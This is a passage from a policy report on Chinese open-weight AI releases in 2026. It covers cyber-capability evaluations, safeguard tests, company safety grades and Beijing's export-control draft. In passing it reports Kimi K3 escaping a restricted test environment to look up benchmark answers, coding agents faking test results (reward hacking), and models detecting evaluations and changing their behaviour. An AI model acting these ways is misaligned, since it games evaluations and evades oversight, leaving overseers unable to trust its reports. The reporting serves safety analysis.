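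This is the clearest example of a Chinese developer openly delaying an open-weight release because of a dangerous capability. It was also a small step, notable mainly for the reason Z.ai gave. Moonshot left 11 days between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights, and 12 days for K3.1 Pro, so Z.ai's delay was only a few days longer than the gaps Moonshot leaves anyway.

A short delay can still help, because security partners could use the time to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers have the model. Stronger refusals help less, because they protect only users of Z.ai's own service and people who run the model unmodified. The model card does not report what the partners found or whether Z.ai changed the weights in response, so outsiders cannot judge what the two weeks achieved.

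GLM-5.3 also uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June. All of the improvement came from further training, so a well-equipped group could have tried to reach similar hacking ability without waiting for Z.ai.

### Moonshot's limits on hacking ability

Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training text of K3.1 Pro. It also removed cyber-related exercises from the model's reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives a score, but kept general coding skills. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

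Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks, and a similar version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

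The cuts therefore reversed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The remaining improvement probably came from better general ability, since a model that writes and debugs software well has many of the skills needed to attack it. Moonshot AI reports that the additional training brought gains in every domain. A developer that wants a top coding model can weaken the model's hacking skills somewhat but may be unable to remove them.

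For an open-weight model, filtering the training data has one advantage over refusals. A model that refuses still has the underlying ability, whereas someone who wants a skill that is missing because of filtering must train it back in, which takes suitable data and hardware. Moonshot has not published evidence on how much effort that would take. The 90.5% result suggests how far such training might go.

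The filter stopped Moonshot from setting a new record among open models on its own test, but it made little difference to what an attacker could download, because V4.1-Flash already scored higher on that test than the released K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's stated aim is also relative, so the company can publish a stronger model than before as long as some other model is better at hacking. The permitted level therefore rises whenever a rival advances, whereas a red line like those in the Shanghai framework would stay fixed.

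### Work at DeepSeek and ByteDance

DeepSeek has worked on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a fault in how its work is graded instead of doing the task. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered the company's methods for reducing this in agents. The problem matters commercially as well as for safety, since a coding agent that fakes its test results is of little use to a customer. In a more troubling case in August, Constantin reports, Kimi K3 escaped from a restricted test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Better training against such behaviour carries over to downloaded copies, at least until someone modifies them, but a developer cannot use it to determine when a model is too dangerous to publish.

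ByteDance has reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety (TechNode, *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department*, 2026). Its head is Wang Yinglei, who previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department grew out of a data team formed in 2023, and most of the work TechNode describes is obtaining, generating, cleaning and checking training data. Its rank in the company could give safety staff more influence, but there is no public sign yet that the department can hold back a model's release.

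### Outside tests of dangerous capability

Outside testers can measure how much harm a model could help someone do, or how readily it refuses to help. Both matter for a closed model, because the developer can keep the safeguards in place, but the first matters much more for downloaded weights, because users can remove them. Refusal tests run on the developer's own service may also reflect filters that do not come with the weights.

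Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the most detailed test of a Chinese model's hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and the leading US models. The testers switched off the US models' system-level safeguards so that refusals would not hide what those models could do.

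ExploitBench consists of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model earns credit for each stage on the way to a complete attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, above GLM-5.2's 24%, but never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average.

The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best US models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven.

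The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They noted that the simulated network had no defenders, that nothing penalised a model for setting off alarms, and that the designers had built in an attack route. The estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is also based on ExploitBench alone, because the way Moonshot hosted the model restricted which tests the institutes could run.

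In late 2025, a team from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested leading models on PACEbench, a set of attack exercises it built that includes real defences. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that seven models managed some simple attacks, but none got past the defences. Kimi K3's success on an undefended network does not contradict that finding, though newer models might get past the defences.

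The US and UK institutes also tested GLM-5.2 and published separate results. CAISI (2026) judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI (2026) reached the same conclusion for narrow cyber tasks.

For GLM-5.3, CAISI again found a lag of about four months behind the US frontier, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Epoch AI measured a longer lag in October, which is consistent with CAISI's finding because GLM-5.3 was about two months old by then.

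EconoTimes also reports tests by Anthropic, in which GLM-5.3 completed an attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from April whose hacking skills had alarmed governments and prompted international warnings, succeeded in 56 of 410. That difference is too small to separate the two, so a model of similar ability was available for anyone to download by the end of August. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued that open weights are a safety problem, so it had a reason to publicise the result, but its figures fit CAISI's estimate well.

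### Outside tests of safeguards

CAICT ran the main Chinese test of safeguards in July 2025 and published the full results that November. It examined 15 open coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four GLM models from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. Testers asked the models to write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code. They checked the responses for ordinary faults, such as incorrect code, and for help with malware.

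CAICT rated one model as "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. When the models wrote code from descriptions, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used more advanced methods to bypass safeguards. They resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

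These are poor results, and CAICT deserves credit for publishing them about some of China's best-known developers. But it kept most of the individual results anonymous, as ChinAI points out. At least five of the nine Qwen models must have been medium or high risk, because only four models in the whole group did better. The totals do not identify the two high-risk models.

The test had no American comparison models, so it cannot show whether Chinese safeguards were unusually weak. Its overall rating also combines faulty code with dangerous code, although a model that writes faulty malware is less dangerous than one that writes malware well. CAICT observed that foreign evaluations focus more on frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. When it tested DeepSeek-R1 with Ant Group, for example, it reported that 6% of the model's reasoning touched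 on sensitive categories and called this a new type of content security risk.

SaferAI, a non-profit, compared GLM-5.2 with leading closed models on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 by only a few months in both fields and refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The refusals make the contrast in safeguards clear, but they also weaken the comparison of hacking ability between GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7.

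CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. The model helped agents develop attacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the US models did. But it seemed harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust.

Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting hacking attacks during the joint UK and US evaluation. An earlier CAISI report found that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them, according to an article in Just Security, a US law and policy journal.

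Safeguards on closed models fail too. Far.AI, another non-profit, found hundreds of general-purpose methods for getting past the refusals of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those companies can fix such flaws for all their users, but Z.ai can do so only for customers of its own service. Better refusals in Chinese open models would still be worthwhile, because many users never modify a model.

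### Concordia's monitoring over time

Most of these tests cover one model at one point in time. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform follows many models from Chinese, American and European developers. It tests them for dangerous capabilities and safety in four areas (cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control) and combines the results into a risk index.

In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety related to loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Version 2.0 of the platform came out on 19 July, so some of the apparent change may come from new tests.

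Both findings can be true, because a model may refuse more harmful requests than its predecessor and still be riskier if it is much more capable. But a combined index is hard to interpret for open-weight models, since it counts refusals in a model's favor even though users can remove them. The ability scores are therefore more relevant to deciding whether to publish a model.

Concordia is well placed to influence Chinese developers because it is based in Beijing, helped write the Shanghai framework and publishes its results by model. It has no power over the companies it tests.

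### The grades for company practice

The Future of Life Institute grades how companies manage risk as well as how their models behave. For its Summer 2026 index, seven outside reviewers judged nine companies on 37 indicators. One reviewer was Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, and xAI is a useful American comparison for the companies with lower grades.

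| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ | D- |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ | D |
| Overall | D- | D- | F | C+ | F |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside testing before release. They did better on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba outscored Meta. Since the previous index, Z.ai's grade had fallen from D to D- and DeepSeek's from D to F. Mistral, a French company that also publishes open weights, had the lowest overall score, so low grades are not limited to China.

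The institute wrote that the Chinese companies' grades for safety frameworks largely reflected the country's regulations rather than the companies' own initiative. It also criticised the companies for leaving the most extreme risks to the government. A Chinese executive could reasonably defend following the state's rules, but only if those rules address the risks in question.

The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, so any careful work they did internally might have earned no credit. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 and Moonshot filtered K3.1 Pro's training data, so the grades may now be slightly harsh on Z.ai.

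### What the tests can miss

Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, put several Chinese models in fictional situations that threatened their goals or continued operation, and found that they often noticed they were being tested and changed their behaviour. MEXC's *Can AI Safety Tests Be Trusted After Kimi Scores 60% Awareness?* (2026) gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for test awareness.

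This is a serious problem for tests of loss of control, because good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It matters less for SaferAI's result, because a model that helps with dangerous tasks even while someone is evaluating it has weak refusals.

Capability test results are best read as a minimum, because another team might get more out of the same weights with better tools, more computing time or further training. Most published results concern hacking, which is easy to score because an attack either works or fails. There is much less public evidence on whether these models would give a novice real help with a biological weapon.

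### Whether a result can bind a developer

Test results can put pressure on a developer only through its reputation, customers or regulators, and so far the pressure from each has been weak.

Reputational incentives can even work against safety. Z.ai used GLM-5.3's high hacking scores both to advertise the model and to explain why it was delaying the weights. A finding of weak safeguards is harder to advertise, but Z.ai did not answer TechCrunch's questions about GLM-5.2, and there is no sign that the criticism hurt demand for the model.

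Customers could demand evidence before they buy. CAICT planned to issue certificates after its tests in June and July 2026, and a bank or a ministry could require one in its contracts. The certificate would be useful if it covered dangerous capabilities and named the version tested. But some customers want a model that helps with attacks and would find one that refuses security questions worse, because defenders often need to reproduce an attack to stop it. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July.

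Regulators have the most power. Uren (2026), in *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks*, predicts that Beijing will restrict very capable open models once hackers use them in ways that embarrass the Communist Party. That is plausible, since China already regulates AI strictly where political control is at stake. If Uren is right, a damaging incident would prompt the restrictions, and a bad test result alone might not be enough. The US government's new voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly does not cover open ones.

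Kimi K3 was the best opportunity for an outside result to change a release. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They reported safeguards that did not prevent attacks and one complete takeover of a simulated network. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* records that Moonshot published the weights on schedule. In fairness to Moonshot, the institutes also placed K3 well behind the best US models, and nobody had set a score that would have required the company to stop the release.

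The criticism may have influenced the next model. Moonshot filtered K3.1 Pro's training data in the months after the evaluation and K3's escape from its test environment. But the company said it did so because it did not want to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and it did not publicly credit an outside test. China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on AI hacking tools only a week before the launch, too late to have prompted changes to the training unless Moonshot knew of the plan beforehand.

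Timing makes it hard for outside testers to do more. CAISI completed its full GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the weights came out. The joint test of Kimi K3 took only a week, but it covered only hacking and used a small set of tests. Developers have recently published weights 11 to 14 days after launch, so finishing a full assessment like GLM-5.2's before then would need earlier access or a developer willing to wait longer.

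## Beijing's policy on open weights and its export licensing

The Chinese government, unlike outside testers, can make a Chinese developer delay a release. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government could certainly stop companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. Until October 2026 it mostly encouraged them to publish. On 16 October two ministries proposed licences for exporting the largest and most capable AI models, and they immediately began requiring companies to register certain transfers of AI technology abroad. Under the draft, a company that wants to publish weights would get its licence almost automatically. China therefore has the beginnings of an official checkpoint before release, but the checkpoint does not yet include a safety test.

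### Why the state backs open weights

The companies publish weights to win users and to make up for scarce servers. The state has wider reasons, two of which stem from a shortage of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China has only 5% of the computing power of the United States, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). In 2025 the four biggest American technology firms invested at least $350 billion in AI, while their Chinese equivalents invested less than $40 billion. China can't match that spending, so it gains from letting developers around the world improve its models at their own expense.

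Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which makes it costly to switch to another company's chips. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to run it well. Liang told the investors that domestic products were quickly reducing Nvidia's advantage, though it still takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's and production capacity remains insufficient.

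Another motive is influence in developing countries. Xi Jinping has promised to help them close the gap in AI, partly through the new Shanghai-based organisation WAICO. Cheung and Wang compare this with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up to offer development finance. But a loan takes years to arrange, whereas anyone can already download Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries that adopt the models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" attached to them. His claim is more a hope than a finding, because a ministry that runs Qwen on its own machines can ignore Chinese norms.

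The last motive is independence from foreign providers. A Chinese bank that relied on a foreign closed model would send its data abroad, and the provider could cut off its access. A closed Chinese model would keep the data at home, but the bank would still depend on the provider. Government departments, banks and the armed forces that have the weights can run a model offline and train it further on classified data. In May, Gu Lingyun of Peking University described open weights as digital infrastructure that bears on sovereignty.

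Only two of these motives, foreign influence and free improvements by foreign developers, require letting everyone download the weights. Chinese ministries and chipmakers could get a sensitive model's weights privately, under contract. If Beijing decided that a model was too dangerous to publish, it could still keep roughly half of what it wants from open weights. It would therefore lose less by restricting the most capable models than its general enthusiasm for open weights suggests.

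### Xi's speech and the Qiushi essay

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot presented Kimi K3. He set out four views on international AI development. In the first, he called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". In the second, he called for greater awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable. The phrase about open source dates back to a 2017 government plan, before today's language models. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them, and thinks some observers misread the speech as a decision in favour of open weights whatever the risk.

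Xi also asked for better measures against loss of control. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. In January he had used the term about future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed that Xi gave safety a prominent place in the speech, whereas Chinese leaders used to mention it near the end, if at all.

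It is harder to tell what Xi meant by "control". In Chinese policy the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati was not sure that the leadership worries about AI systems pursuing their own goals. She thought an essay published the day before the speech in the Communist Party's top theory journal leaned towards a broader idea of human control, in which people keep their own judgement and power.

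A later essay in the same journal, Qiushi, was more explicit. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, from November 2026, warned that the most advanced models were already showing signs of slipping out of human control and that a runaway cycle of self-improvement might put humanity's survival at risk. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment judged that no Chinese outlet of similar authority had used stronger language on the subject. The essay does not bind companies, but it makes it hard to argue that the Party regards loss of control as a purely Western worry, and Chinese officials who want stricter release rules can cite it.

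### Tiers and a negative list

Chinese legal scholars have proposed ways of reconciling openness with security. The best known came from Chen Bing of Nankai University, at a round table that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court held in May 2026. Chen would divide open-source technology into three tiers:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would file it with a regulator and could then release it freely.
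- Strategic and frontier technology would face real export controls and a security assessment.
- Developers would in principle not open-source core technology that bears on national security, or would share it only within a strictly controlled group.

The middle tier matters most for safety coordination because models such as Kimi K3 would presumably fall into it. The security assessment it requires before release is roughly what Western safety frameworks require of their signatories. Chen's scheme, as Cheung and Wang describe it, does not specify which dangers the assessment would cover or what result would stop a release. A regulator could use it to test for biological weapons risks, or to check for political content and trade secrets.

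Huang Li, whose research has support from a major state fund, proposes a "negative list" of models that nobody may open-source. It would cover any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

The rule on weapons is workable if testers can agree on what counts as help, but the rule on vulnerabilities is too broad. Z.ai advertises GLM-5.3 as the best available model at finding software flaws, and most strong coding models can find some, so applying the rule literally would end the release of leading open models. A usable version would need a threshold, perhaps the ability to carry out a complete attack on a defended network. Testers would also have to measure the model's ability with its refusals disabled.

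In late July, tiering moved beyond academic journals and reached a national audience through Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) had also called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the talks covered foreign access to the companies' unreleased models. Officials raised the possibility of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence, which suggests they worried at least as much about losing valuable technology as about what the models might do.

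### Why Beijing had not restricted releases by August

Webster, who edits the DigiChina project at Stanford University, asked in mid-August why Beijing had let companies publish DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. He offered a set of hypotheses based on conversations with Chinese and foreign experts.

Webster doubts that the Party will act once open models help dissidents organise, though many foreigners expect it to. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people in China has to pass several identity checks on monitored platforms, and the models themselves have some political restrictions built in. Running the best models at full capacity can also require hardware worth millions of dollars. A movement strong enough to overcome these obstacles would threaten the Party with or without AI.

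Webster takes cyberattacks more seriously as a possible trigger. But China was already very vulnerable to foreign hackers, so a better open model changes the nature of the problem more than its scale. The threat also depends on who the attacker is. Anthropic found alarming vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos by combining a new model with skilled staff and a great deal of computing power. A group would become newly dangerous to China only if it already had the skill, hardware and motive, and lacked only a slightly better model. Webster isn't sure that such a group exists.

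The risk of biological and chemical weapons could also change officials' minds in Beijing, especially after a convincing demonstration. Even then, they might prefer to have dangerous material removed from training data or to require stronger refusals. Webster does not address whether such measures would be enough. Refusals are clearly not enough for downloaded weights, though filtering the training data offers more protection.

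His final reason is that China trails the United States, so if advanced models turn out to be dangerous in some unexpected way, the Americans will probably find out first, and Beijing can then stop the next Chinese release. This policy is sensible as long as the warning comes early enough. Even the lag of roughly six months that Webster cites leaves little time to notice an incident, agree on its cause and write a rule, and by then a Chinese laboratory may have finished training a similar model.

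Other analysts expected restrictions sooner. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported on 8 July that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent as models like GLM-5.2 approached the frontier. Later that month, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China predicted in DigiChina's collection that Xi's speech would lead to more pre-release testing and stricter rules on what companies could publish. She also thought Beijing wasn't ready to abandon open source, because cheap Chinese models offer a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology.

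Webster had asked whether officials would accept an open model as capable as Mythos. Less than two weeks later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview's success rate in Anthropic's attack-writing tests, and no public order stopped the release. That supports Webster's view that Beijing tolerates a good deal of cyber risk. In October the ministries proposed controls, as Schaefer and others had expected, but these would leave most open releases alone.

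### What Announcement No. 48 does

MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48 (2026), issued jointly with the science ministry on 16 October, proposes draft additions to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. It also creates a temporary duty, effective immediately, to register exports of the same technologies.

The catalogue covers prohibited technologies, which companies cannot export, and restricted technologies, which they need a licence to export, as China Daily explained after an earlier revision. The draft would add 40 technologies, 14 of them prohibited and 26 restricted. Twenty-three concern AI and cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The other 17 come from biomedicine and solar power. The ministries asked for comments by 15 November on the technologies, the thresholds and the easier procedures for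 some exports. The figures below are from the draft and may change in the final catalogue.

Preparation began in the first half of 2026, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), so Kimi K3 cannot have been the original cause. Research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies commented on early versions. Two lawyers who took part told Yuyuan Tantian that the final draft reflected many of the companies' concerns.

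The registration duty runs until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register on MOFCOM's website before it exports a listed technology, including in deals that it has begun but not completed. Four situations trigger the duty:

1. The company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent.
2. It licenses technology in China for use abroad.
3. The technology's owner or actual controller changes to a foreign entity.
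4. MOFCOM specifically requires registration, by a notice or similar means.

The company must identify itself and the recipient, and state the destination country, the technology and its intended use, and the value of the deal. These main items don't include safety test results or a description of safeguards. MOFCOM's spokesperson said the purpose was to learn how much demand there is for such exports, manage them better and guard against potential risks. Registration therefore tells officials what is leaving the country, but the announcement doesn't provide for MOFCOM to approve or refuse a registered export. Officials who learn of a worrying export in advance could presumably contact the company.

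### The tests for a restricted model

The draft restricts the core technology of a large model if the model meets any one of three tests, which Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out:

- Its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

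Regardless of size, models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" would be restricted, and those trained on the more sensitive "core data" would be prohibited.

Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters) and Qwen3.8 (2.4 trillion) both exceed the 2-trillion threshold, so the size test alone would make them restricted. Rong also includes Baidu's closed model ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 1.6 trillion, falls below the threshold, but Rong counts it among the world's top ten models, which would be enough to make it restricted.

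The compute test is much harder to meet. A standard estimate multiplies three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to adjust the weights. The largest open models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small share of the parameters, the active ones, processes each token. A model with 95 billion active parameters needs about 570 billion operations per token, so it would have to train on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. Training it on 40 trillion tokens would take 2.3 × 10^25 operations, less than a quarter of the threshold.

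| Active parameters | Training tokens needed to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 40 billion | about 417 trillion |
| 95 billion | about 175 trillion |
| 200 billion | about 83 trillion |
| 2 trillion (every parameter active) | about 8 trillion |

The last row shows why the two numerical tests give different results. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it can be far over the size limit and far below the compute threshold. If every parameter were used for every token, a model with 2 trillion parameters would cross the compute threshold after a fairly short training run, and the two tests would catch much the same models. Whether a Chinese open model from 2026 is caught probably depends mostly on the size test.

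The formula also leaves out much of the last phase of training, on which Moonshot spent heavily for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the final rules count that phase, some models will be closer to the threshold than they appear in the table. Companies cannot apply the test themselves until the ministries define what to count.

A developer could avoid the size test by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The ranking test might still apply, but it is the vaguest of the three because a model's rank depends on the list used. Kimi K3.1 Pro came 13th on Agent Arena and would rank higher on some other lists. A company also can't be sure of its model's rank before launch, and that rank can change whenever a rival releases a model. A model could therefore drop out of the top ten within weeks while remaining just as dangerous.

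All three tests measure how advanced a model is, which is only loosely related to how much harm it could do. None of them would catch a small model trained to design pathogens. Two other items in the draft address dangerous uses more directly. One would prohibit exports of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and the other would restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. Both descriptions fit specialised hacking tools, but it isn't clear whether they also cover a general model that is good at hacking, such as GLM-5.3. The ministries' answer will matter a great deal for open weights.

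### What counts as an export

Whether a company needs a licence depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, MOFCOM's spokesperson told Xinhua. The same model can therefore require a licence in one case and not in another, depending on how foreigners get access to it.

| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers it through an API, an app, a website or online software | Not a technology export |
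| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not a technology export |
| Installs it on a customer's systems abroad | Export that needs a licence |
| Runs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Has already published the weights | Outside the controls |

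The spokesperson described automatic licences as, in rough translation, "issued as soon as filed". Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) distinguishes between models that are already open and future open releases, as do the table's last two rows. The new rules therefore do not apply to the weights of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but they do apply to those of ERNIE 5.0, because Baidu has kept it closed.

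This arrangement is backwards for preventing misuse. A company would need an ordinary licence to install its model for one foreign bank with a contract and a known address, but the licence is automatic if it publishes the same weights to everyone, including criminals. Leaving API services out of the controls makes more sense for safety, because the developer keeps control of the model.

The exclusion for published technology also limits what enforcement could achieve. If a company posted its weights without a licence, MOFCOM could punish the company, but the files would already be public.

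### The first registrations

According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered by 22 October and had then completed open-source releases and licensing for use abroad. English reports made this sound like official approval. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes a translation in which the companies "obtained" open-source and overseas licensing rights. In the original Chinese, they completed a formality and then the releases. Yuyuan Tantian's post doesn't name the models, and neither company immediately replied to questions from Reuters, so outsiders cannot check which transfers the companies registered.

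The report helps to clarify whether open releases fall under Announcement No. 48, which does not list publishing weights among its triggers. An open licence lets people abroad use the technology, and two developers apparently registered in connection with open releases, so companies seem to treat publication as licensing for use abroad. The form suits such releases badly because it requires a recipient and a country, while an open model has no particular recipient and is available worldwide.

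Kimi K3.1 Pro, the most capable open-weight model in the world, was a harder test of the new system. Moonshot introduced it about a week after the duty began and promised the weights by 4 November, as *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reported. The model is well over the size threshold, but Moonshot still released the weights on time, so whatever it had to file did not delay them.

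The comment period closed on 15 November. Registration is the only binding part of the scheme until the ministries put a final catalogue into force.

### A safety measure or an industrial one

MOFCOM gives safety as its first reason for the AI items. Its spokesperson warned that non-state groups or malicious actors could use malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, and said the controls should help keep AI under human control. The draft's biomedical part also has a clear safety purpose. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, the draft would prohibit exports of techniques for genetically modifying pathogens or for enhancing their traits by growing them through repeated generations.

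Most of the package looks more like industrial policy than safety policy. The draft covers 12 solar technologies, for example, which raise no concerns about loss of human control. Companies could still sell solar panels abroad, but they would need permission to export the most advanced methods of making silicon, wafers and cells, and they could not export the methods for certain new types of panel at all. The draft would also bar companies from selling ownership of gene therapy platforms but let them license their use. Similarly, foreigners may pay to use a Chinese AI model through an API while the technology stays in China.

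The previous revision followed the same logic. In July 2025 China added methods of making lithium-ion batteries to the catalogue. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes this as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in these methods. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the Party-owned newspaper Global Times, cited experts who welcomed the new draft as a way to stop core technologies from leaving the country. MOFCOM also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, which makes sense for protecting a lead but not for safety, since an outdated technique can still be dangerous.

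The Manus case is the obvious recent model for the registration trigger for a change of control. Manus, a start-up that built an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China's planning agency prohibited the deal in April 2026, and by August Manus was independent again. Rong sees the case as an important reason for the new controls, and the controls as the start of a stage in which sovereignty over technology comes first. Yang (2026), in *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs*, had already reported in July that China was considering tighter export controls, which would also cover foreign purchases of start-ups and could appear in the next revision of the catalogue.

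The draft therefore serves both to prevent misuse and to protect technology, though not equally. The items on malicious code, vulnerabilities and pathogens address real dangers. The rules for large models mainly keep valuable technology from foreign buyers, with an exception for open weights because the state gains influence by giving them away. The ministries would be unlikely to have made publication one of the easiest ways to export a model if their main aim had been to prevent misuse.

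### Whether a licence could carry safety conditions

The licensing structure could still serve as a safety check later. China now has numerical definitions of an advanced model, a system in which developers declare transfers abroad, and a draft that would require a licence for first publication. The ministries could keep licences automatic for most open models and attach conditions to those for restricted models. A company might have to submit results from biological and cyber capability tests, run with the model's refusals disabled, and wait for a fixed period before uploading the model files. These conditions would give Chen's middle tier some specific requirements, and Huang's negative list could supply the grounds for denying a licence.

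Such a change would probably not need a new law. MOFCOM can require registration in more cases by issuing a notice, and it plans to adjust the catalogue regularly. The export rules treat open source leniently, but the ministries could narrow this concession for particular models. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing isn't closing off the supply of open models for now but has made clear that it can. Concordia AI likewise called the controls "not the end of open weight" in the title of its October briefing.

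A company would also find it hard to escape the controls by moving abroad. Transferring its technology to a foreign owner would fall under them, and outbound investment rules that took effect in July cover the movement of companies and their shares. No pledge constrains Moonshot to a comparable degree, and the company signed neither of the two main ones.

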